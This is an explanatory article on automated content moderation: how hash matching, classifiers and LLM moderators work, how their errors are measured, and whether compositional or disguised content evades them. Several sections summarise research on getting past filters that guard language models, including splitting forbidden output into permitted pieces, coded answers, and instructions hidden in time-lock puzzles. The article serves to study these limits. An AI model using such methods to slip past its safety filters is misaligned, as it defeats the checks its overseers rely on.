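# Can automated content moderation be evaded by combining harmless elements or disguising harmful ones?

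## How automated moderation works and how its errors are measured

Content moderation means finding posts, images, videos and messages that break a website's rules or the law, and deciding what to do about them. The website may delete an item, show it to fewer people, put a warning in front of it or leave it alone. For many years software did only a modest share of this work. It filtered spam, blocked words on a list and recognised copies of known illegal images. EFF, an American digital-rights group, traces the shift towards automation from 2017, when Facebook described its fairly new use of artificial intelligence against extremist material, to 2020, when the pandemic suddenly cut the number of human moderators and platforms turned to software. Automation is now normal. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*,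 and software makes most removals, often before anyone has seen the post.

Moderation software usually receives less at each step than a person would see on the screen. What it receives greatly affects whether people can get harmful material past it by disguising the material or building it from harmless pieces.

### The path of one post

When someone uploads a photograph with a one-line caption, most large platforms combine the same components to process it. Platforms differ in how they do this, and they publish few details.

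An early check turns the photograph into a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, and looks for that code in a database of hashes of images that people have already identified as illegal. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of the file. A perceptual hash summarises how the picture looks, so a resized copy still produces nearly the same code, and the program counts how many bits differ between the two. PhotoDNA, a widely used system that Microsoft began developing in 2009, originally turned each image black and white, divided it into squares and measured the shading of each square. Microsoft states that PhotoDNA cannot identify a person or an object in a picture, and the same is true of fingerprint matching in general. Because the technique only finds copies of known images and does not examine captions, a new image passes this check whatever it or its caption shows.

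Operators of hash-matching systems must choose how many bits can differ between two images' hashes before the images no longer count as a match. Raising this limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training image generators, reports this problem in removing duplicates with a 64-bit perceptual hash. As the limit rose, the program began to group unrelated pictures that shared only a layout, such as a shoe and a memory card, each centred on a white background. The hashes of some unrelated pictures differed by a single bit. The error rates will not carry over to PhotoDNA and a database of abuse images, because the algorithm and the collection are different, but the same trade-off applies.

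British regulation now addresses this choice. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, tells certain services to use perceptual matching against intimate images shared without consent. A service must balance its misses against its false matches, record how it did so, and review the balance at least every six months. Human moderators must check an "appropriate proportion" of what the software detects. In November, IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* announced that further rules would extend hash matching for child abuse imagery to more sites, including pornography services.

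A new photograph matches nothing, so it goes to moderation classifiers, which are models that score content for rule-breaking and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Engineers train them on thousands of examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that these classifiers learn whatever the labelled violations have in common, without ever being given the rules. When the rules change, engineers have to retrain them.

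Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes some models that look for nudity in photos and others that process text. In such a system, one model processes a photo and another processes its caption. The text model receives a string of characters without the font, the position on the screen or the accompanying picture. It receives words inside the photo only if another program extracts them first. It is unclear how common this separation still is. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* that existing approaches work primarily on images in isolation. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who work at TikTok, describe models that combine video, images and text as standard in *Filter-And-Refine*. Neither paper includes a survey of what platforms run. The TikTok team is closer to practice, but a platform can have a combined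 model and still send it only a small part of its traffic.

A newer kind of checker is the LLM moderator, a large language model that receives written rules along with the content and answers whether the content breaks them. Some are vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, prints a template of the input to an LLM moderator. Besides the post and the policy, the template has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, which is far more context than an image classifier has. It has no slot for the replies under the post or for the conversation that the post joins.

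OpenAI reports that in some recent launches its own LLM moderator and related safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power. It therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes on only the content they flag. TikTok similarly uses a lightweight program, the router, to compare each new upload with a bank of known high-risk videos and drop those that don't resemble them. In the live trial by Wang and colleagues, the router dropped 97.5% of the traffic, and the whole system needed 1.5% of the computation required to run the large model on everything. The team acknowledges that if the router drops a harmful video, the large model never checks it. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the written policy.

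Uncertain cases go to human reviewers. At Meta, one model makes a prediction and a separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. Reviewers record which policy they applied, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes how those labels feed back into training. Software settles some user reports without human review, according to Meta's account of how it ranks cases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, recommends using language models to point reviewers to the relevant clause of a policy, but notes that the models' final verdicts can be inconsistent.

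Meta is testing what it calls "AI-first enforcement", but promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that users can still appeal decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues for keeping such procedures because a model can only draw on the past, while a community has to keep interpreting its own values. Appeals mostly correct wrongful removals, such as a deleted holiday photo, because users whose harmful posts stay up have no reason to complain. The platform then depends on someone else to report those posts.

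Companies use the same kind of classifier to screen what people ask AI systems and what those systems produce. OpenAI, for example, uses small classifiers to pick out conversations about biology or self-harm, which its LLM moderator then reviews.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier typically outputs a number between 0 and 1. To turn that number into a decision, somebody must choose a threshold, say 0.8, above which the platform acts. The threshold affects both posts that break the rules and posts that do not, and four measures describe the result.

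Recall is the share of harmful items that the system catches; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that did break the rules. Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks the rules, or the share of all views that go to such content.

Take 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, so that prevalence is 0.1%. A classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds respectable. It catches 900 of the 1,000 bad posts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which comes to 9,990. Of the 10,890 flags only 900 are right, and precision is about 8%. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for prevalence, the general rule is:

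precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Better recall would hardly improve precision. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 bad posts, precision would be only about 9%, because there are so many harmless posts that the wrong flags would still far outnumber the correct ones. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), based on work at the image-sharing site Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags wrong.

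Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors. The middle row below repeats the example. The other figures are invented, but they show a typical pattern.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Misses | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 980 | 20 | 49,950 | about 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 400 | 999 | about 38% |

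Which row is best depends on what happens to a flagged post. If the platform deletes it, the middle row means eleven wrongful deletions for every correct one, which few platforms would accept. If the platform only sends it to a reviewer, people look at 10,890 posts to find 900 harmful ones, which may be acceptable when the alternative is looking at a million. A platform can therefore set a high threshold for deletion and a lower one for review. Removing acceptable content is called over-moderation, and leaving harmful content up is called under-moderation.

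Adjusting the threshold is less useful with some LLM moderators. Liu and colleagues found that their model's scores clustered near 0 and 1 because its written reasoning had usually reached an answer before it produced the score. If hardly any posts score between 0.3 and 0.7, moving the threshold within that range changes almost no decisions. To address this, they had the model reason through the same post several times and combined the results.

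Changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that cannot tell harmful content from harmless content. EFF cites documents leaked from Meta by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which report that the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, while its systems also missed much hate speech. The same users can therefore be subject to both too much moderation and too little.

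### Reading the numbers

Published figures often confuse these measures. The European digital-rights network EDRi (2024) reported that LinkedIn's software flagged 75 items as child abuse material in 2021 and that human reviewers confirmed 31. EDRi calls this a false-positive error rate of 59%, but in the terms above it is a precision of 41%. The false positive rate is the 44 wrong flags divided by all the harmless items LinkedIn scanned, and it could be tiny. EDRi uses the case to reject the European Commission's claim that such tools are 99.9% accurate. If accuracy means precision, EDRi is right. If it means the share of all scanned items that the software judged correctly, 44 wrong flags are compatible with 99.9% accuracy, provided LinkedIn scanned well over 44,000 items. Both figures could be true, but only precision measures how likely a flag is to be correct.

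Prevalence also varies a great deal, and precision rises and falls with it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that 2.7% of a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky were judged unsafe when labelled by hand. If prevalence in the example were 2.7% instead of 0.1%, the same classifier's precision would rise from 8% to about 71%. Precision measured on one platform, or on a test set in which half the items are harmful, is therefore a very poor guide to precision on another platform. Prevalence also depends on whether posts or views are counted. Dobi and colleagues define it as the views of rule-breaking content divided by all views. If the 1,000 bad posts in the example got ten views each and all the others got a hundred, prevalence by views would be about 0.01%, a tenth of the figure by posts.

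Recall is the hardest of the four to measure. To estimate precision, a platform has people check a sample of what the system flagged. To estimate recall, it also has to find the violations the system missed among everything it didn't flag. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about one violation. Pinterest gives every item some chance of selection, but a higher chance to widely viewed items and those with high risk scores. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. An LLM labels the sample, and experts check its labels against their own.

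This work is careful, but it is weakest at measuring evasion. A post altered to get a low risk score rarely enters the sample, and when one does, its large weight makes the estimate unstable. If the alteration also fools the labelling model, the post is counted as harmless. The TikTok results have a related gap. Wang and colleagues report that their large model scored 61 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 37 for a conventional classifier. However, they drew the test videos from those the router had let through, so harmful videos it had dropped could not count as misses.

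All four measures also depend on there being a correct answer. The two people who labelled the Bluesky posts agreed well but not perfectly, and a third settled their disagreements. At Pinterest, experts who reviewed the model's false positives typically found borderline material rather than clearly harmless pictures.

### Harmless parts and disguised ones

Compositional harm arises from a combination of parts that are each acceptable alone. Guan and colleagues give the example of a harmless picture of a protest with a caption that attributes it to a different event. The caption would pass as an ordinary sentence on its own, but the combination is deceptive. Another of their examples, a picture of a foreign street with a caption telling someone that the sender knows their address, fits the definition less closely, because a text classifier might well flag that caption without any picture.

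An adversarial input is content that someone has deliberately changed so that a moderation system misjudges it while people still understand it. Meta gives the mild example of an image with false health information and a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar along the top. People see at once that the two are the same, but software may treat the screenshot as new. The error is the same whether or not the person took the screenshot to evade moderation. Meta adds a third version in which two small wording changes make the headline true. Software that allows enough difference to match the screenshot to the original may also remove the corrected version.

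In the protest post, the picture and the caption are each acceptable on their own and neither is disguised, so an image classifier that passes the picture and a text classifier that passes the caption are both correct. In the screenshot, one part does break the rules, and the software fails to recognise it. A test has to treat the two cases differently. If the testers label pictures and captions separately, they will not count the protest post as a miss, and recall will look better than it is. Altered content is hard to measure because ordinary posts come mostly from people who were not trying to hide anything. A recall of 90% on those posts is an average, and recall may be much lower for the people who were.

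Some content combines separate elements and also disguises them. For example, a person can divide a message between a picture and its caption and also distort the lettering in the picture. A model will miss the message unless it receives both the picture and the caption and can read the distorted letters.

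## What theory says about judging the parts of a post separately

A platform that runs one model on pictures and another on captions has to combine their scores into one decision. The simplest method is to add the scores and flag the post if the total passes a threshold. A proof shows that this method must get some combinations wrong, however good the two models are.

### Two pictures and two captions

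A picture of a skunk captioned "Love the way you smell today" is an insult, and so is a picture of an empty desert captioned "Look how many people love you". The skunk post is a standard example in this field, and *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) repeats it. If the captions are swapped, both posts are odd but not insulting. A platform that bans insults should therefore remove the two original posts and keep the two with swapped captions.

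| | "Love the way you smell today" | "Look how many people love you" |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | insult | harmless |
| Empty desert | harmless | insult |

Let *s* and *d* be the scores that the image model gives the skunk and the desert, let *m* and *p* be the caption model's scores for the smell caption and the people caption, and let *T* be the threshold. To get all four posts right, the system needs:

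- *s* + *m* > *T* (skunk insult)
- *d* + *p* > *T* (desert insult)
- *s* + *p* ≤ *T* (harmless)
- *d* + *m* ≤ *T* (harmless)

Adding the two insult lines gives *s* + *d* + *m* + *p* > 2*T*, while adding the two harmless lines gives *s* + *d* + *m* + *p* ≤ 2*T*. These contradict each other, so no choice of scores and threshold can satisfy all four lines. Further training of either model cannot fix this, because it only changes the four scores.

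The system can classify three of the four posts correctly. Suitable scores are 0.6 each for the skunk and the smell caption, and 0.2 each for the desert and its caption. With a threshold of 1, the system then flags the skunk insult at 1.2 and passes both harmless posts at 0.8, but it misses the desert insult at 0.4. If engineers raise the desert and its caption to 0.6 each, all four posts total 1.2, so the system also flags the two harmless ones.

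Other ways of combining the scores fail for a similar reason. The platform might multiply them, take the higher one, or flag a post whenever either model flags its part. Under all these rules, a higher score for one part never makes the whole post look safer. Suppose the skunk scores at least as high as the desert. A system that catches the desert insult, which uses the people caption, must then also flag the skunk with that caption, even though that post is harmless. If the desert scores higher, a system that catches the skunk insult must also flag the harmless post that pairs the desert with the smell caption.

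So the proof rules out only systems that grade how bad each part is and then combine the grades. A model that reads the picture and the caption together can still learn that the smell caption is an insult next to a skunk. The proof also leaves open the use of separate models, as long as they pass on what they found instead of a grade. If one outputs "skunk" and the other outputs "compliment about smell", another program can have a rule for that pair.

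A single model that receives both the text and the image may still score them separately. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, distinguish additive models, whose score is a text score plus an image score, from interactive models, whose score cannot be split that way. A linear model given a joined list of image and text features is additive, since each feature's contribution to the score does not depend on the others. They tested both kinds on artificial data in which the right answer depended only on how two lists of numbers related to each other. The linear model was right 52.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and two interactive models were right 99.0% and 99.6% of the time.

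The linear model could not use what information theory calls synergy. If the four posts in the table are equally common, someone who sees only the picture or only the caption has a 50% chance of guessing whether the post is an insult, while someone who sees both can always tell. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) describes synergy as a change in the prediction when both parts are available, compared with using either alone. The table has the same pattern as the logical operation XOR, the classic example of synergy in *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables* (2016).

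For some collections of posts, adding a picture's score to its caption's score classifies every post correctly. These collections can be identified by drawing a dot for every picture and every caption, and a line between each picture and caption that are harmful together. Such scores exist if and only if the four-post pattern appears nowhere in the drawing. A drawing without this pattern is called a chain graph. *Some spectral properties of chain graphs* (Ghorbani, 2017) lists equivalent definitions, citing 1990 work by Hammer, Peled and Sun. In a chain graph, the pictures can be ranked by riskiness so that any caption harmful with one picture is also harmful with every picture ranked above it.

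That seems plausible for gore, since a gloating caption that is unacceptable under a photo of a minor injury is also unacceptable under a photo of a worse one. It is much less plausible for insults, which depend on how the words and picture combine. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) targets this weakness with benign confounders, which are harmless near-copies of hateful memes with only the image or only the text changed.

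### How quickly combinations multiply

With 1,000 images and 1,000 captions, there are 2,000 parts to judge but a million pairs. At ten seconds each, one person could label the parts in under six hours but would need more than a year of full-time work to label the pairs. The number of possible sequences grows far faster. There are 1,000⁵, or a quadrillion, ways to send five messages in a row from a set of 1,000, and a computer checking a million sequences a second would need almost 32 years to check them all.

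A platform only has to check the combinations people post, and it needs to read a picture and its caption together only once. The large number of possible combinations is mainly a problem for training and testing, because any set of examples covers only a tiny part of what people could put together.

Combinations become a problem for a live moderation system when their parts arrive separately. In a group chat with 1,000 earlier messages, a new message forms 1,000 pairs and 499,500 groups of three with them. A model that reads the whole exchange at once doesn't have to check these groups one by one, but it can only connect the messages it receives.

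Checking every pair would not be enough. Suppose three replies contain a person's name, a street and a house number. Only all three together reveal where the person lives. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports the same pattern in the software around AI agents. The researchers tested all eight combinations of turning updates to three components on or off, and in some cases only the combination with all three updates on caused a violation. This shows that such cases are not just theoretical, but it doesn't show how often they occur on social media. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) applies the idea to sets of individually harmless images.

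### Facts that are not in the post

Some harm depends on facts that are not in the post. "See you outside your office at six" is an ordinary message from a colleague, but it is a threat if it comes from a former partner whom the recipient has blocked on three other accounts. A system that receives only the words cannot tell the two messages apart, and if it gives both the same answer, it is wrong about one of them. A human moderator who saw only the message would have the same problem.

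Earlier posts matter in the same way. The reply "Go for it" is harmless under a post about a job application but encourages suicide under a post about suicide. Similarly, a vision-language model that reads the protest picture and its false caption together can still mistake the post for honest news, unless it also has information about where the picture was taken.

Extra context helps when it differs between harmful and harmless posts. The account details in Meta's template for its LLM moderator could distinguish some harassers from some colleagues, but without the conversation a model could not distinguish the two uses of "Go for it". Some relevant facts, such as what happened between two people offline, are not in any platform's records.

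### Permitted pieces that form a forbidden whole

Two groups of computer scientists have tried to prove more general limits on filters. Both wrote about filters meant to stop users from extracting something dangerous from large language models, and their results apply only partly to posts.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, imagine a filter that checks each answer from a language model against a set of permitted texts. They observe that any complex text consists of simpler expressions and a structure for combining them. A user can therefore ask for permitted pieces in separate conversations and assemble the forbidden whole afterwards. The filter may judge every piece correctly and still fail, because it checks each piece without the others or the structure. In principle the provider could check every combination of permitted answers in advance, but the 2024 version,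 *Position*, calls this infeasible.

The argument assumes a user who knows the structure and which pieces to ask for. Taken to its extreme, it would imply that the alphabet is dangerous, since every forbidden text consists of permitted letters. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the letters don't help a user who must already know the forbidden text to arrange them. How much the pieces help therefore has to be judged case by case.

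Their formal theorem concerns coded answers. It has three assumptions:

- The model can follow an instruction to rewrite its answer in a code.
- The recipient may know how to decode the answer, and the filter does not know which code the recipient has.
- A coded version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden too, if the recipient can decode it.

For any text that the filter permits, some one-to-one code turns a forbidden text into that text, and the recipient might have the code. By the third assumption, the filter must then forbid the permitted text too. A consistent filter must therefore block everything or allow everything. Unlike many impossibility results in computer science, this one holds for texts of limited length.

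The theorem's assumption about decoding is weak for public posts on a platform, because a post meant to hurt or persuade strangers has to be readable by them. If thousands of readers know the code, moderators can learn it too and, with time and effort, update the filter to recognize it. Algospeak, the coded words that users adopt to avoid real or supposed automated moderation, is a public code of this kind. The theorem fits small groups much better, because their members can agree on a code in private and then post sentences that look innocent to everyone else. Human moderators then have the same difficulty as the software. But such posts also have no effect on outsiders, so they are not adversarial inputs in the usual sense.

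A system can judge a single meme as a whole because the platform already holds the picture, the words and their arrangement. This is harder when the pieces are spread across different posts, accounts or websites, but readers then have to find the pieces and work out how they fit together. If someone publishes instructions for that, moderators can find those too. Readers must also want to assemble the pieces, which is more likely among members of an extremist group than among people who happen to scroll past.

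AI systems can also supply the pieces. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can produce harmful material by combining models that are each safe when tested alone.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a different weakness, the gap in computing power between a filter and the model behind it. The filter reads each prompt and should block those that would lead to harmful output. It has to use much less computing power than the model, or there would be little reason to use the model instead of the filter.

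Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long, fixed amount of computation to open it, and using many computers at once does not help. A well-known version asks for the value of

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, where *n* = *p* × *q*

Here *p* and *q* are large prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who knows only *n* has to start with *r*, then square and take the remainder *t* times in a row, perhaps a billion times. The person who made the puzzle knows *p* and *q* and can use them to replace the exponent with a much smaller one. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works without the primes.

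Ball and colleagues show that a time-lock puzzle can conceal a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the instruction, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one that contains a puzzle. It also concerns a model built to look for puzzles in its input. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but they reply that an outside filter is supposed to work for any model, so one counterexample refutes a general guarantee.

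The gap in computing power is realistic. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), cites Meta's safety filter Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models that such filters protect. Platforms have the same imbalance inside their own systems, as with TikTok's router and OpenAI's first-stage classifiers.

When people read a post, however, the reader takes the place of the guarded model, and a person cannot do the billion squarings needed to solve a puzzle hidden in a caption. The theorem therefore applies directly to screening prompts for AI systems, but hardly at all to hateful memes. It would matter for posts if readers used software to recover the hidden message, but those readers would again be a group with a private arrangement. Ball and colleagues also cover a similar case, in which the model and the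 malicious user share a secret key. Under a weaker cryptographic assumption, even a filter much stronger than the model then fails.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter checking a model's answers can fail even when it uses more computing power than the model, provided the harm is hard to recognise. They note that if it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful, a filter is trivial to build. Their example of a hard case is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients. Most people who see the skunk meme understand the insult within seconds, so the theorem gives no reason to think that software must miss it. An investment scam with professional-looking documents is closer to the business plan, because readers may not discover the harm until they have lost their money.

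### What the proofs leave open

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as one that forbids every program that would eventually do something harmful. But if texts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so an error-free filter exists for any fixed list of forbidden texts.

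Amer and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the theorem about codes, because what Glukhov and colleagues forbid depends on what the recipient can decode, so it is not a fixed list. It also does not help much in practice, because nobody could write the list down. With 100 possible characters, there are 10⁵⁶⁰ different captions of exactly 280 characters, and the proof gives no efficient way to do without the list.

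An impossibility proof also doesn't show how often a filter fails. Amer and colleagues stress that theirs sets no minimum on a filter's average error, and the same is true of the proof about the skunk and the desert. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful posts in a million, a system that adds scores could miss every post whose parts are harmful only in combination. The proof holds whether there are ten such posts, which could lower recall by up to one percentage point, or 500, which could lower it by up to fifty.

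Hessel and Lee have some evidence that understanding ordinary posts may not depend much on reading the picture and text together. Their method replaces a trained model's scores with the closest possible sum of a picture score and a text score. This cut accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on a set of image questions designed so that models need both the image and the question. They also tried it on seven tasks using posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, such as recognising sentiment or predicting popularity. In many cases it made little or no difference, even with models that could use interactions between picture and text. But none of the tasks was about harmful content, and models have improved a great deal since 2020.

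Researchers can also use formal methods to study one particular classifier instead of all possible ones. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined safety classifiers built on three language models and proved that every one had "safety holes", regions where harmful content can get past it. This is stronger evidence about those classifiers than any general theorem. But the regions are in the models' internal numerical representation of text, and proving that they exist does not show how many real posts fall into them.

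Amer and colleagues also give a formula for deliberate evasion. The minimum expected loss per use is *α* × *σ* × *λ*, where *α* is the probability that the user is an adversary, *σ* the probability that the adversary succeeds, and *λ* the least damage from a success. Suppose one post in a thousand comes from someone trying to evade moderation, and half of these attempts work. Then 500 harmful posts in every million get through, although they add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. Both probabilities have to be measured, because the theory does not provide them.

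## Experiments with harmless parts that are harmful together

The proofs don't show how often moderation systems miss compositional harm, but experiments can measure it. The results vary widely. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, caught 76% of harmful picture sets in one 2026 test and 11% of harmful videos in another. Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers made their material and what they counted as catching the harm.

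### Hateful memes and their harmless near-copies

Researchers still use *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, a test that Facebook released in 2020. Its makers narrowed more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States down to 162,000 memes. Annotators then removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful without any picture, and memes that broke other rules, which left about 46,000 candidates. To avoid copyright problems, the annotators rebuilt memes by putting the original words on a licensed stock photo that kept the meaning. Other annotators rated the results for hatefulness.

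Annotators then made the benign confounders by looking for the smallest change to each hateful meme that would make it harmless. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses, or keep the skunk and replace the compliment with a plain remark about how skunks smell. A model that has learned to associate one picture or phrase with hate will wrongly flag the confounder that contains it.

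The finished collection has 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40% are hateful only when their parts are combined, 10% have a part that is hateful by itself, 40% are confounders, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. Half are therefore hateful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A model given only the picture classified 52.0% of the memes correctly, and one given only the text classified 59.2% correctly. Averaging the scores of a picture model and a text model gave 59.7%, barely above text alone. The best model processed both together and reached 64.7%, compared with 84.7% for people. A revised version of the paper reports 69.5% for the same model, possibly because the organisers of a competition based on the memes changed about a tenth of the labels partway through. The people were trained annotators but not experts, and the original raters agreed only moderately with one another,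 so some of the answers marked wrong are open to dispute.

The proof about adding scores does not fully explain why averaging did poorly. A hateful meme and its two near-copies match only three of the four posts in that proof, so averaging could in principle have done much better here.

Facebook offered $100,000 in prizes for better models, and more than 3,000 people entered. DrivenData, the company that ran the competition, lists the results on its page *Hateful Memes*. The top five entries had accuracies of 70–75% and AUROCs of 0.79–0.84. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful meme a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The third-placed team's paper, *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), gives a slightly higher accuracy, 76.5%.

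One entrant, Zhong (2020), did far better by exploiting the confounders. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* reports that about 40% of the test memes came in groups of three, in which one meme shared its picture with the second and its words with the third. The meme that shared both was almost always the hateful one. On the development set, this rule alone labelled about 98% of such memes correctly without interpreting them. Together with a similar rule for pairs, it raised accuracy to 86.8%, above the score for people. Zhong describes this as first place, but it lies well outside DrivenData's range for the top five, so the official results apparently left it out. Zhong concedes that the rules may not be practical in the real world. A hateful meme on a platform does not come with two harmless near-copies that could be used to identify it.

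Newer models have come close to human accuracy without this trick. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model that scored 63.4% before any special training. Training it on labelled memes raised this to 75.6%, and their method, ProKDA, raised it to 83.5%. ProKDA trains the model first on background facts from Wikipedia and explanations of how each meme's picture and words work together, then on the labels, and finally gives it extra training on memes where its predictions were uncertain. A rival method that used a model ten times larger, but without training on labels, reached 75.8%.

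That does not establish that software now interprets memes as well as people do. The memes have been public since 2020, so newer models' general training data may include some of them. Xu and colleagues also left out closed models such as OpenAI's, because safety filters may stop those models from answering questions about very harmful memes. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) tested closed models on 354 memes about COVID-19. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had an accuracy of 78.8%. That test used real memes and the label "harmful" instead of "hateful", so the two scores are not directly comparable.

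### Sets of harmless pictures

Many social media posts contain several pictures, and sometimes no words. Jiaxian Lv and colleagues at Tsinghua University built a test for such posts in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (July 2026). For an earlier project, *ShieldVLM* (2025), members of the same group collected 2,100 picture-text pairs in which the picture or the text seems harmless on its own.

The new dataset has 1,434 harmful sets in seven categories. The largest are regulated goods such as drugs and weapons (289 sets), hate and extremism (270) and violence (239). The other four are self-harm, gore, financial crime and sexual content. In the paper's opening example, three ordinary pictures together imply a suicide.

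The team generated most of the harmful sets from scripts. Language models expanded each category into narrow topics and then into concrete harmful scenes. A model then split each scene into visual clues and gave each clue its own picture. Every picture had to be harmless alone, the style had to stay the same, and the full set had to evoke the original scene. Image generators produced the pictures from the descriptions. The team also took 640 existing picture sets from two collections for testing how well models compare images, relabelled them, and found that some were harmful as well.

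Three general models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, first labeled the sets of pictures. A set got an automatic label only if all three agreed. The models often disagreed, so the team recruited four annotators with PhD-level training, and two of them independently reviewed each set. They looked at each picture separately before judging the set as a whole. If the two annotators disagreed, they discussed the set with the team, which revised or dropped sets that remained ambiguous.

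The team matched the harmful sets with an equal number of harmless ones. They used 2,294 sets for training and kept 574 for the test, 287 harmful and 287 harmless. The table gives the main results. MiShield is the team's own model, trained from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| System | Pictures | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | joined into one | 16% | 97% |
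| Llama Guard 4 | separate | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | separate | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | separate | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | separate | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | separate | 94% | 67% |
| MiShield | separate | 92% | 90% |

Commercial services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10% and 30% of the image sets. All four commercial services are built to take a single picture, so the team pasted each set onto one canvas for them. This put them at a disadvantage, since pasting also lowered the catch rate of GPT-5.4 from 76% to 59%, Opus 4.6 from 94% to 64% and MiShield from 92% to 70%.

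Joining the pictures explains only part of the services' poor results. GPT-5.4, also given joined pictures, caught more than three times as many harmful sets as OpenAI's moderation service. Llama Guard 4 did slightly better with joined pictures, at 9%. The moderation services were made to find harm visible in a picture, and no single picture in these sets contains any.

### How many harmless posts a platform would flag

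Half of the test sets are harmful, a much higher share than on any platform. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 picture sets, of which 100 (1%) are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. If the systems had the same error rates as in the test, they would produce the following results.

| System | Harmful sets caught, of 100 | Harmless sets wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16 | about 345 | about 4.5% |
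| GPT-5.4 | 76 | about 620 | about 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | about 3,240 | about 3% |
| MiShield | 92 | about 970 | about 9% |

These levels of precision are far too low for automatic deletion. If MiShield's flags went to reviewers instead, the reviewers would check about 1,060 sets to find 92 harmful ones. With GPT-5.4, they would check about 700 to find 76. For each additional harmful set it finds, MiShield wrongly flags about 21 more harmless sets than GPT-5.4. Whether that is worth it depends on the harm and the number of reviewers. Opus 4.6 is much harder to justify, because it finds two more harmful sets than MiShield but wrongly flags about 2,270 more harmless ones.

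The figure for Opus 4.6 may be too high, because its published results seem inconsistent. It did not clear 94 of the 287 harmless sets, but its published precision of 85% implies that it flagged only 47. Perhaps it gave no usable answer for the other 47. If a platform let such posts through, Opus 4.6 would wrongly flag about 1,620 sets instead of 3,240, still well above MiShield's number.

The sample is also small. MiShield wrongly flagged 28 of the 287 harmless sets, so its true rate of wrong flags on harmless sets could easily be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. That would mean roughly 680 to 1,360 wrong flags.

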